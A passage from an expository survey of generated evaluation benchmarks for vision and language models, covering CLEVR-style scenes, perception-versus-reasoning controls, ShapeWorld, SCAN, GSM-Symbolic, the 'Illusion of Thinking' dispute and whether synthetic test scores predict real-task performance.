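| right | wrong | The image offers a shortcut, or the text is hard to use, like a long list of coordinates. |

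A third version helps with the second row. In it, the model first describes the image in its own words and then answers from that description alone. If it does as well as with the correct text, it can see and reason but has trouble doing both at once. If it still fails, it probably misread the image or left something out of the description.

*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) used this version on four models, which wrote their descriptions before receiving the question. Answering from the description instead of the image lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the model. On those benchmarks, then, a model's description contains nearly all the visual information the model can use.

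In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) ran all three versions on 16 open-weight models. Each puzzle shows one creature of an invented kind and several creatures that are not of that kind. The model has to say which new pictures show the same kind. Every creature has a shape, a texture and a pattern, and only one of these defines the kind. Suppose the example is a furry, striped cat. If a furry, striped dog is not of the same kind, neither fur nor stripes can define the kind, so the cat's shape must.

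The scores are averages of a model's accuracy on pictures that show the kind and on pictures that don't, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Image | Own readings as text | True attributes as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.9 | 71.4 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.1 | 71.9 | 84.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 61.7 | 68.1 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 53.0 | 45.0 | 46.0 |

In a fourth version the models also received the correct rule, and 13 of the 16 then scored 100%. Ogata and colleagues use these results to define two gaps:

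reasoning gap = score with the rule − score with the true attributes

perception gap = score with the true attributes − score with the model's own readings

InternVL3.5-38B has a reasoning gap of 4 points and a perception gap of 28, while Qwen3-VL-32B has a reasoning gap of 22 and a perception gap of 6. The two models score within five points of each other on the images, so one could not tell from the image scores alone that they fail for different reasons.

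A model can have a small perception gap and still perceive scenes poorly. Qwen3-VL-2B has a gap of one point, but it does no better than guessing even when given the true attributes, so better perception could not have helped it. Ogata and colleagues report that reasoning is the larger problem for every Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 model, but for the smallest ones, the experiment can't show whether perception is also a serious problem.

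The three large models also scored five or six points higher when working from their own readings of the images than from the images themselves. Wang and colleagues found something similar when models had to combine two counts from a CLEVR scene. Some of the loss evidently comes from having to see and reason in a single step.

Two stronger models, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 88.6% and 90.4% with the images. The team did not run the text versions on them because of the cost. The scores fell to 71.4% and 74.8% when the team no longer told the models about shape, texture and pattern, or that only one of them mattered. The images had not changed, so a low score on them can also mean that the model did not know what to look for.

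The team built a second set of puzzles from photographs of newly discovered species. Nobody has a complete list of the attributes in those photographs, so the text control is possible only for the generated creatures.

### Does text really replace the image?

The control assumes that a model given a full description no longer needs the image. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by cutting off a model's access to the image partway through its answer.

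A vision-language model converts the image into a sequence of tokens, the units it also uses for text, and can draw on them each time it writes another token. The team blocked this connection from a chosen point onwards and measured how much accuracy fell. Their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had to count the objects of a given colour in generated scenes of six or seven objects, reasoning in writing before it answered. It did so under four conditions:

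- without a description
- with a complete description, which listed every object's attributes but not the count
- with a partial description, which was the same list without the colours
- with an unrelated text of the same length

With the complete description, blocking the image did not change accuracy, no matter when the block began. Without a description, blocking the image lowered accuracy, and the losses with partial or unrelated text were about as large or larger. A text version of a scene therefore has to include every attribute the question needs, however long it is.

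The model's own writing had a similar effect. Without a description, a block that began after 32 tokens reduced accuracy about two thirds as much as one at the start, and a block that began after 64 tokens reduced it only a little. In another experiment, the team replaced the stored image with that of a different scene. If the model had not yet written down the colours it needed, its answers shifted towards the count in the other scene. The swap had less effect once the model had written them down.

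When the model answered without any written reasoning, blocking the image during the answer did not lower its score, because the model had already taken in what it needed while processing the question. An unchanged score therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored the picture. Osaka and colleagues repeated the description test on photographs from GQA, and the score again did not fall when the description was complete. This result is weaker evidence because the description included the colour that the question asked for.

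### StateSight

Lin (2026), in *StateSight*, removed nearly everything from the picture except its spatial structure. The benchmark has three tasks, each with 300 generated images:

- **Cube nets:** The image shows an unfolded cube with a letter on each face, and the model names the face that will lie opposite a highlighted one.
- **Towers:** The image shows stacks of cubes from an angle, and the model counts all the cubes, including hidden ones that support others.
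- **Grids:** The image shows a 10 by 10 grid with some gray cells, and the model counts the connected gray regions. Cells that touch only at a corner are not connected.

Thirty people answered 20 items from each task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube nets | 59.3 | 53.3 | 80.8 |
| Towers | 33.3 | 18.7 | 68.8 |
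| Grids | 28.3 | 7.3 | 64.3 |

To find where the models went wrong, Lin asked both to show their working on 30 items per task. Of the 180 answers, 64 were correct. An automatic classification attributed 72 of the 116 errors to a wrong reconstruction of the scene and 41 to a wrong procedure, with three left over. By this measure, about 62% of the errors were failures of seeing, if the written working reflects how the models reached their answers.

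StateSight did not include a text version, although the generator stores the height of every stack and the state of every cell. This matters because both models ran with reasoning switched off and had to answer in at most 128 or 64 tokens, and GPT-5.5 received the images at low detail. Finding the connected regions among 100 cells takes many steps, so a model that has to answer immediately might fail even with the grid written as ones and zeros.

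Claude's results on the grids are some evidence for this. It got 9 of 30 right when it showed its working, compared with 22 of 300 (7.3%) when it answered directly. If its accuracy on the 30 items were still 7.3%, it would get nine or more right less than once in a thousand attempts. Lin warns, however, that those items may have been easier than the rest.

Some towers may also have no single correct answer. A tall stack can completely hide a shorter one behind it, and Lin's description of the generator mentions no check for this. Such items would lower the scores of both people and models, so the most useful items are those that people find easy. On 19 of the 60 items that people answered, at least 80% of people were correct. Both models solved eight of these 19, exactly one model solved each of another six, and neither solved the remaining five. Of the 22 items that fewer than 70% of people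 got right, neither model solved 16. The items that neither model solved were therefore mostly ones that many people also got wrong.

### ActiveVision

The widest gap between people and models is on ActiveVision, a benchmark designed to require repeated looking (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers*). It has 85 items, five for each of 17 tasks. The tasks include following a rope through a tangle, counting the separate regions in an aerial view and finding shapes that differ between two panels.

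For each item, a program first drew random shapes or curves and computed the answer. Then GPT-image-2, an image-generating model, redrew the picture as a realistic scene, for example by turning curves into ropes on driftwood. The models being tested received only the redrawn picture.

The second stage removes CLEVR's guarantee that the stored answer matches the picture. If the image generator adds a crossing or loses a shape, the picture changes but the stored answer does not. Ogata and colleagues also used an image generator for their creatures, and they discarded 497 of 1,600 pictures after checking them by hand. In ActiveVision, three people agreed with the stored answers on 96.1% of items on average, and the best of them agreed on 83 of 85, so very few of the answers can be wrong.

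GPT-5.5, the best model, solved 9 of the 85 items at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 7 and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. With neither the image nor reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 2, so it could answer few items from the question alone. Because it also solved only 2 with the image when reasoning was off, the difference between 9 and 2 can't be attributed to the image alone.

More reasoning helped very little. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning from none to the maximum made each item cost nearly a hundred times as much, and the model got seven more items right. On three tasks that involve listing what lies along a path, the models usually went wrong within the first two steps, and none listed a whole path correctly in any of 18 runs.

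Zhang and colleagues designed the items so that no short description could contain the answer. Twenty scattered dots, for instance, take twenty pairs of coordinates to describe. This makes the usual text control awkward, but an experiment that let three models write and run their own image-processing code partly replaces it.

| Model | Solved by looking | Solved with code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 43 |
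| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 21 |

The models evidently knew how to work out many of the answers but could not get the necessary information by looking. One of GPT-5.5's errors illustrates this. The task was to count the enclosed areas in a connected network of points and lines, which is

lines − points + 1.

The network had 68 points and 77 lines, so the answer was 10. GPT-5.5 used the right formula, but its code lost part of the network in a cobblestone texture and detected only 56 points and 67 lines, so the model answered 12.

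Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models lack active observation, the habit of returning to an image to test an idea. The low scores could also occur because the image encoding loses fine details. These models encode the image once, before they begin to answer, so looking again would not recover any details lost in the encoding.

### Newer models and the errors that remain

ActiveVision tested models from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have followed. In October, *AdaLoop* (2026) reported results on 24 visual tasks, including point counting, jigsaw puzzles and folding. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6%, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3%. On a second set of items, drawn from a different distribution, they scored 80.6%, 73.0% and 48.7%. Because the tasks differ, these scores don't show how the newer models would do on ActiveVision, but they do show that the best models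 can now solve many purely visual puzzles.

Models are still weak in other visual abilities. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. The first eight models tested all failed the same 461 of its 2,876 items in each of three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, leads outright in 11 abilities, but no model scores above 45.3% on recognising the content of text in images.

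*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examines the errors strong models still make on easy questions. It tested 18 models on 544 questions, 316 of which included an image. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Perception errors accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%).

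Claude Fable 5.2, one of the 18 models tested, assigned these causes. For each question a model got wrong, Claude read one of that model's wrong answers. The team spot-checked Claude's labels, but no humans labeled the errors independently. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the exercise, chose the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of wrong answers to perception. The two models could share a bias, but the perception figure doesn't depend on a single judge.

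The choice of questions also affects perception's share of the errors. At least one model had to get each question wrong during development, so the set over-represents whatever was hard for those models. Since 58% of the questions have an image, about 58% of the errors would involve one even if images posed no special difficulty. Perception's share is higher than that, but not overwhelmingly.

The effect of extra reasoning is better evidence. Kelly and colleagues grouped similar questions into sets of four and measured how often a model got all four right on four tries each. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced this score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 points on visual ones. As with ActiveVision, more reasoning did little to help a model that had misread the picture. People showed the opposite pattern of difficulty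 from the models, with their highest accuracy on visual questions (84%) and their lowest on mathematical ones (76%).

These questions were not generated from scene graphs, so Kelly and colleagues could not replace the image with an exact description. They had to infer the cause of each error from the answer, whereas Ogata and colleagues could change the input and measure the effect.

### Earlier practice on CLEVR

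A model's score on CLEVR may also reflect training on similar questions, because anyone can download the CLEVR training questions and their answers. *VILA²* (2024) lists CLEVR among the datasets used to train a vision-language model. *MindVL* (2025) lists 10,000 examples each from Super-CLEVR and CLEVR-Math, a set of arithmetic problems about CLEVR scenes.

InternVL2.5 also had such practice, since its training data included CLEVR-Math, Super-CLEVR and GQA, according to *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024). Kamali and Kordjamshidi call its 90.3% on CLEVR a "zero-shot" result, and they did no training of their own, but the model had already been trained on a great deal of similar material.

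A model can't have memorised the answers to questions about newly generated scenes, but it may have been trained on CLEVR's three shapes, sentence templates and strict meaning of "behind". It may also have learned patterns, such as that questions with long descriptions tend to have the answer "no". This training could give it an advantage over an equally capable model that lacks it, even on new scenes. Changing the shapes and the wording as well would remove more of that advantage.

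### Does training on generated scenes transfer?

Some developers use CLEVR-style tasks as training material because a program can produce any number of questions and check the answers automatically. This suits reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training strengthens the behaviour that led to a reward. R1-V, a 2025 project, applied reinforcement learning to counting objects in CLEVR-style scenes.

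*Reason-RFT* (2025) trained models on CLEVR-Math and tested them on Super-CLEVR to see whether they could apply what they had learned about blocks to vehicles. Both sets consist of rendered scenes with template questions, so success would be weak evidence of how the models handle photographs.

Qwen2-VL-7B scored 98.6% on CLEVR-Math before the study's training began, which left little room for improvement. After 100 steps of training on questions and answers without reinforcement learning, its score had dropped to 68.4%, and after 2,187 steps it had recovered only to 95.0%. The high starting score may come from earlier training on similar data.

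Researchers can easily produce large gains on questions from a single generator, as Wang and colleagues did with their CLEVR questions. Such gains can also come from hints, as Brown and colleagues found with template questions about videos.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and Oxford, examined transfer under tighter control. The team generated about a million CLEVR-style scenes, with extra shapes such as crosses and pentagons, and trained models both to understand pictures (by describing them and answering questions) and to draw them from descriptions. They then removed a concept from the training data for one skill but kept it in the data for the other. For example, a model might draw yellow objects but never come across "yellow" in a caption or question. All the tests used more scenes of the same type, so they measure transfer between the two skills,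 not transfer from CLEVR to photographs.

Colours and shapes did not transfer between understanding and drawing in either direction. A model that had encountered yellow only when drawing did no better on questions about yellow objects than one that had never encountered yellow. Spatial relations, sizes and numbers transferred in part from understanding to drawing, but only numbers transferred from drawing to understanding, and only slightly.

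The team then trained the models for another 2,000 steps on data that included the missing colour or shape. Models that had drawn it before learned to answer questions about it faster, and their accuracy over this period averaged 13 to 27 points higher than that of models that had never encountered it. The models that had drawn yellow had apparently learned something useful about how it looks, even though they had failed every test of it, perhaps because they had never had to answer "yellow". A model can therefore answer a question about a colour wrongly because it hasn't linked the colour's appearance to its name, even in a scene as simple as CLEVR's.

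## Can a generated test support a claim about reasoning in general?

FiLM answered 97.7% of CLEVR's test questions correctly. Anyone who concludes from this that FiLM can reason is making four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| FiLM can answer new questions from CLEVR's generator. | many test questions with correct labels, and a score well above the blind baseline |
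| It does so by finding, relating and counting objects. | questions on which a shortcut gives a different answer, or experiments inside the model |
| It can do the same in other tasks. | results on those tasks |
| It can reason. | a definition of reasoning, and several different tests that agree |

A CLEVR score supports claims only about new questions from the same generator, in the mix that generator produces. A GitHub user tallied the answers in one family of counting questions and found that 20 of 7,911 were above five. A model that could not count past five would lose about a quarter of a percentage point on that family, too little to notice.

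### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem when they began to test intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly. They call such a quantity a construct. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the construct it claims to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply the idea to benchmarks for language models. Four of the kinds of validity they describe matter most here:

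- Content validity means that the questions cover all the important parts of the construct.
- Ecological validity means that the test is relevant to real situations.
- Convergent validity means that scores agree with scores on other tests of the same construct.
- Discriminant validity means that scores agree less well with tests of different constructs.

CLEVR has high content validity as a test of its own 26 operations because it uses each of them many times. It has much lower content validity as a test of reasoning in general, which also includes planning, explaining causes and noticing that a premise is false.

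Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These shares are approximate because most papers were judged by a single reviewer, and when two reviewers judged the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

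One of the team's examples is GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. They consider it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people interpret its scores as a measure of "logical reasoning". People may be tempted to interpret CLEVR scores just as broadly.

### Unit tests for models

The researchers who built the early generated datasets mostly made modest claims for them. Andreas and colleagues wrote that success on SHAPES was "by no means a sufficient condition" for robust question answering, though they believed it was necessary. Johnson and colleagues warned that a hand-built system might pass CLEVR, and NS-VQA, which was partly hand-built, later passed it.

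In *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing*, Kuhnle and Copestake (2017) make the fullest case for generated data, and they too call such data "necessary, though not in itself sufficient". They compare it to unit tests, small automatic checks that each cover one part of a program. A program can pass all its unit tests and still be useless, but failing one means it has a fault somewhere.

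Kuhnle (2020), in *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds*, explains why tests of a specific ability need artificial data. Someone who wanted to know whether a system can count would probably make pictures with different numbers of objects, rather than collect photographs from the internet, ask strangers to write questions about them, and select those that begin "How many". Kuhnle therefore separates two kinds of evaluation. Application-focused evaluation measures how well a system does a particular job, and needs data from that job. Capability-focused evaluation checks for one well-defined ability and should end in a clear pass or fail.

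On this view, a model that overfits a suitable capability test has learned the ability, so overfitting is not a concern. This is true only if a model cannot pass the test without the ability, and CLOSURE showed that models can pass CLEVR without it. Kuhnle recognises that gains on artificial data may mean nothing in practice, usually because the designers specified the ability too loosely and tested a simpler one.

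### FiLM on ShapeWorld

Kuhnle and Copestake's own generator, ShapeWorld, draws flat coloured shapes on a black background and produces statements about them for a model to judge true or false. It builds its sentences with a broad grammar of English instead of CLEVR's fixed templates. In *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018) used ShapeWorld to train FiLM on one kind of statement at a time, with 500,000 examples of each. The last column gives the scores, compared with 50% for guessing, on test images that also include new numbers of objects and new combinations, such as red squares.

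| Kind of statement | Example | Familiar images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is a red square. | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Logic | There is a cyan square or a circle is green. | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Numbers | At least two shapes are green. | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Quantifiers | More than half the pentagons are red. | 97.7 | 97.0 |
| Spatial relations, two shapes in the picture | A cross is to the left of a square. | 85.1 | 61.3 |
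| Relations, more shapes | A red cross is to the left of a yellow shape. | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| Relations within a description | The left circle is blue. | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Superlatives | The lowermost yellow shape is a circle. | 50.8 | 50.2 |

FiLM learned existence, logic, numbers and quantifiers almost perfectly, but it learned practically nothing about relations when there were more than two shapes. It had done well on relations in CLEVR, where they are common.

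The network could learn the harder relations. It reached about 95% on them after first training on scenes with only two shapes. Training on a mixture of simple and harder scenes also gave about 95% with the right proportions, but the model stayed at chance when simple scenes made up 45% or 60% of the data. Kuhnle and colleagues suggest that CLEVR's easy questions likewise help models learn its hard ones.

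"How Clever Is the FiLM Model, and How Clever Can It Be?" concludes that performance on CLEVR does not transfer to all data of a similar kind. But the FiLM model in that experiment was trained from scratch on data from ShapeWorld, a different generator. The experiment shows that a design that learns relations from one generator's data may not learn them from another's. It can't show that a skill learned on CLEVR failed to carry over, because the copy of FiLM that failed to learn relations had never seen a CLEVR question.

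ShapeWorld also helped to identify a method that FiLM had learned. To check whether most of the dots in a picture are red, one can pair each red dot with a dot of another colour and see what is left over, or compare the two numbers. *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models* (2018) adapted an experiment that psychologists had used to tell which strategy people follow. It tested FiLM because FiLM had scored almost perfectly on CLEVR. A model that runs programs would have been unsuitable, because its program would have specified the strategy. FiLM's accuracy fell as the ratio between the two numbers approached one, so ten against nine was harder than ten against five. People show the same pattern when they estimate numbers at a glance. FiLM had apparently learned to estimate, which is a different ability from exact counting, although both can score well on the same questions.

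### Is success really necessary?

The claim that success on a test is necessary for an ability is a strong one, because it means that any model that fails the test lacks the ability. ShapeWorld provides two counterexamples.

Kuhnle and colleagues first gave FiLM image features from a network trained on photographs, as Perez and colleagues had done for CLEVR. FiLM then reached only 65–70% on existence statements. When it learned its own image features from ShapeWorld pictures, with the rest of the design unchanged, it reached 100%. The low score therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures, not from difficulty with "there is".

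The second problem was overlapping shapes. FiLM scored 55.2% on statements about numbers when shapes overlapped and 99.6% when they didn't. A researcher who had tested FiLM only on the overlapping version would have concluded that it can't learn to count.

CLEVR's generator also defines "behind" strictly, so a model that uses the word as people do will sometimes be marked wrong. People matched 92.6% of CLEVR's labels, so they would fail a test with a pass mark of 95%, even though they have the abilities CLEVR is meant to test.

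Researchers can rule out some of these explanations with control questions. *LRR-Bench* (2025), a test of spatial understanding, takes some of its pictures from the computer game Minecraft. Models might fail because they don't recognise Minecraft's blocky objects, so the benchmark also includes questions about the objects themselves. Models identify them almost perfectly, which makes poor recognition an unlikely cause of the failures. But the models could still have trouble judging distance or movement specifically in Minecraft pictures.

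Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument from necessity in its strongest form in *SYNCR*, a benchmark of 4,000 questions that each require a model to combine information from two to four simulated videos, for example to work out how much later one camera started recording than another. They call it a "unit test" and write that a model that can't reason about clear simulated objects "will inevitably fail" on real footage.

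The SYNCR results suggest that a model can do badly on simulated videos and still answer many questions about real ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 26.7% on SYNCR, where guessing scores 24.4%. On two sets of questions about real videos from the MVU-Eval benchmark, it scored 55.0% and 61.5%, within 16 points of the best open-weight models in the study. These scores don't show that Qwen could do SYNCR's tasks with real footage, because the MVU-Eval questions don't require the same precise measurements.

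A failure is therefore good evidence of a missing ability only after controls have ruled out the pictures, the wording and the generator's definitions as causes. SYNCR's human baseline is one such control. People averaged 89.5%, so most questions are clear enough to answer. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 64.5%, which therefore reflects a real weakness of some kind. But people scored only 68% on the questions that ask which object moves fastest, so some of the models' errors there may come from speed differences that are hard for anyone to see.

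### bAbI and SCAN

Generated benchmarks for text raise the same questions. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering: A Set of Prerequisite Toy Tasks* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI. A simulator moves characters and objects around a small world, describes what happens in short sentences, and computes the answers to questions. In one kind of story, Mary picks up the milk in the kitchen and walks to the garden, and the model has to say where the milk is. Each of the 20 tasks targets one ability, such as counting, negation, deduction or finding a path, and a model passes a task if it scores at least 95%.

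Within two years, *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (2016), by Henaff, Weston and colleagues, reported a model that passed all 20 tasks after training on 10,000 questions per task. The training and test stories came from the same simulator, so the scores show that the model could keep track of objects and places in such stories, but not that it could follow a newspaper report. Even if the tasks are prerequisites for reading, as the benchmark paper's subtitle suggests, a model that passes them all may still lack most of what reading requires.

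Lake and Baroni (2017) aimed SCAN, introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*, directly at new combinations. SCAN's grammar produces about 20,000 commands, such as "jump twice", and translates each into a sequence of actions, in this case two jumps. When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random, recurrent networks such as LSTMs translated over 99% of the test commands correctly. They then held back particular commands:

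- In one version, the networks trained on commands that need short action sequences and took the test on commands that need longer ones. The best network got about 21% right.
- In another, they saw "jump" only by itself, alongside "walk twice", "run left" and many other combinations of the remaining verbs. On commands that combined "jump" with other words, the best network got about 1% right.
- When "turn left" was the expression held back in the same way, the best network got about 90% right. The action of turning left also occurs in commands like "walk left", so the networks had practised using it in longer sequences.

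Like CoGenT and CLOSURE, SCAN shows that a near-perfect score on randomly chosen test questions reveals little about how a model produces its answers. A network that had learned a general rule for "twice" could apply it to "jump" without training examples that combine the two words.

Later work with SCAN also suggests that a model can fail a test it is able to pass. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues gave an OpenAI language model a few worked examples and asked it to translate SCAN commands. When the examples showed ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model got 16% right on the version with longer sequences. When 14 examples showed how to break a command into smaller commands first, the same model got at least 99% right. Someone who had tried only the first prompt would have concluded that the model could not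 generalize to longer commands.

### GSM-Symbolic

A generator can also produce variations on questions that people wrote. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. The reasoning stays the same, so a model that understands a problem should solve its variants equally well. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the variants, and the team concluded that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the models had seen the original problems during training, since GSM8K is public.

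Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, all open-weight, and found that the accuracy of only eight changed by a statistically significant amount. The small number of original problems is part of the reason. Suppose a model solves 80% of the variants and is equally good at the originals. Its score on the 100 originals then has a standard error of up to

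√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or four percentage points, so a gap of that size can easily be luck. That most models declined together adds less than it seems to, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happen to be slightly easier than their variants, every model will appear to get worse.

The original problems were slightly easier in one respect. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contain larger numbers, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a problem, so a problem that mentions 12 and 350 gets 1.08 + 2.54 = 3.62. Allowing for this measure explained half of the remaining significant changes. Mistakes in multiplying large numbers are evidence about a model's arithmetic, not about whether it can work out which numbers to multiply.

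The result also depended on how the prompt was written. Each prompt began with eight solved problems, and the team rewrote the solutions in four ways, two in ordinary language and two as computer code. For five of the eight models, including Llama 3 8B, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant with any of the rewritten prompts.

The models may still do worse on the variants, since a test with 100 original problems can miss a moderate decline. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, did significantly worse on them with both of the ordinary-language prompts. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also added an irrelevant remark to each problem, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Accuracy dropped by up to about 65 points, and by about 17 points for o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time. The new analysis doesn't cover that experiment.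 Drops of that size are too large to be chance, though a model may also treat every fact in a school problem as necessary to the solution, as pupils often do.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, several of the same researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested models that reason in writing before they answer, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time, including the Tower of Hanoi and a river crossing. The models did well up to a certain puzzle size and then failed completely. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The team took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far such models can reason.

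Some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present. With a boat that holds three people, this is impossible for six or more pairs. The Apple team tested these cases anyway and scored every answer as a failure. Alex Lawsen pointed this out within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits the AI model Claude Opus as co-author. The Apple team's simulator checked every move a model proposed, but the team evidently did not check that a solution existed. CLEVR's generator checks for ill-posed questions and discards them.

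Lawsen's other main objection concerned the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. The models had to write out every move, and Lawsen argued that long solutions would not fit into the space allowed. When he instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen discs, models could write one.

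The lack of space explains the failures on the largest towers but not the earlier ones. If each move takes about ten tokens, a solution for ten discs needs around 10,000, and the models could use 64,000. Small slips are a better explanation for part of the decline. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the puzzle with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1).

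With p = 0.999, the chance of getting every move right is 77% for eight discs, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve. A model whose small error rate per move stayed the same would therefore appear to collapse, only because the answers get longer so quickly. Most people would also slip somewhere in a thousand moves, even if they knew the method.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated both puzzles. When the researchers used only river crossings that have a solution, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still began to fail at around eight discs, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. The original study therefore found a real weakness in carrying out a long procedure, but its most dramatic result came from a fault in the test. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, which are well behind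 current ones.

### Do generated tests predict results on real tasks?

The most direct way to find out whether a score carries over is to test many models on both generated and real tasks and compare the results. BYO-Eval did this with matched chess scenes, and other studies from 2025 and 2026 have compared less similar tasks:

- *SciCoQA* (2026) asks models to find places where a scientific paper and its code disagree. Some of the disagreements are real, and the researchers planted the others.
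- Ghazanfari and colleagues compared SYNCR with the real videos of MVU-Eval.
- Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, defined 43 small grid worlds with programs. A model explores a world freely and then has to predict hidden parts of it, notice a changed rule or plan a route to a goal.
- *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models that control robots in a simulator and in reality.
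- *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (2025) trained language models on generated problems about networks of points and lines, and then tested them on real-world tasks.

| Generated test | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted disagreements | real disagreements | 0.94 |
| Simulated videos (SYNCR) | real videos, two kinds of question | 0.86 and 0.92 |
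| Grid worlds | fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.89 |
| Grid worlds | competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 0.26 |
| Simulated robots | real robots | 0.18 to 0.58 |
| Network problems | real-world tasks | −0.34 |

The correlation is highest where the generated task is nearly the same as the real one, as with the planted disagreements. A simulated robot also does the same job as a real one, but the simulator leaves out much of what makes the job hard. In the study, agreement was poorest on tasks that need precise alignment, such as inserting tubes.

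SYNCR's high correlations depend a good deal on the weakest models, which did badly on everything. Among the eight open-weight models with the best SYNCR scores, the rank correlation between those scores and performance on real videos is only about 0.37 for one kind of question and 0.48 for the other. The CLEVR scenes in CVT-Bench likewise separated strong models from weak ones but did not separate models of similar ability.

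A high correlation also doesn't show that two tests measure the same skill. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains this kind of problem with a latent factor model, which treats each score as the sum of a hidden ability and an error:

score = λ × ability + error.

Suppose the hidden ability is a model's overall ability, and the strength of its influence, λ, is 0.95 for each of two tests, with all quantities standardized. If the errors are unrelated, the tests will correlate at 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 even if they share no specific skill. Ghazanfari and colleagues acknowledge that general ability with videos could explain their result.

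*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) gives an example from text. It tested how well language models can recover a generated mathematical expression from another model's description of it. Across at most ten models, rankings on this narrow task had a correlation of 0.98 with rankings on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on dozens of school and university subjects. Reading expressions and knowing history are different skills, so the shared factor must be something broader. The task barely showed discriminant validity, which requires a test to correlate less with unrelated tests.

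The grid worlds seem to do better in this respect, since scores on them correlate with software repair but hardly with mathematics. But Warrier and colleagues tested only five models. If five models were ranked at random, a rank correlation of 0.9 or stronger, positive or negative, would arise one time in twelve. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.80 between counting objects in generated scenes and success at robot tasks, also for five models, and calls it only a suggestive trend.

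The same study has better evidence from a training experiment. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three different ways, using only rendered images, and then tested it on photographs of 50 hand-built stacks of cardboard boxes. The original model solved 2 of the 50, and the three trained versions solved 12, 14 and 19. The differences between the trained versions could be due to chance, but the improvement over the original model is too large for that. The experiment shows transfer from rendered images to photographs, though only for counting boxes in stacks.

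Even a perfect ranking of models wouldn't show how well they do on real tasks. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), language models solved 84–88% of the tasks in ClassEval, a set of programming exercises written for testing, but only 25–34% of comparable tasks from real software projects. People wrote ClassEval's exercises, so this kind of gap can arise whenever a person or a program invents simplified versions of real tasks. *SciCoQA* accordingly recommends planted errors for comparing models and real ones for measuring how good they are.

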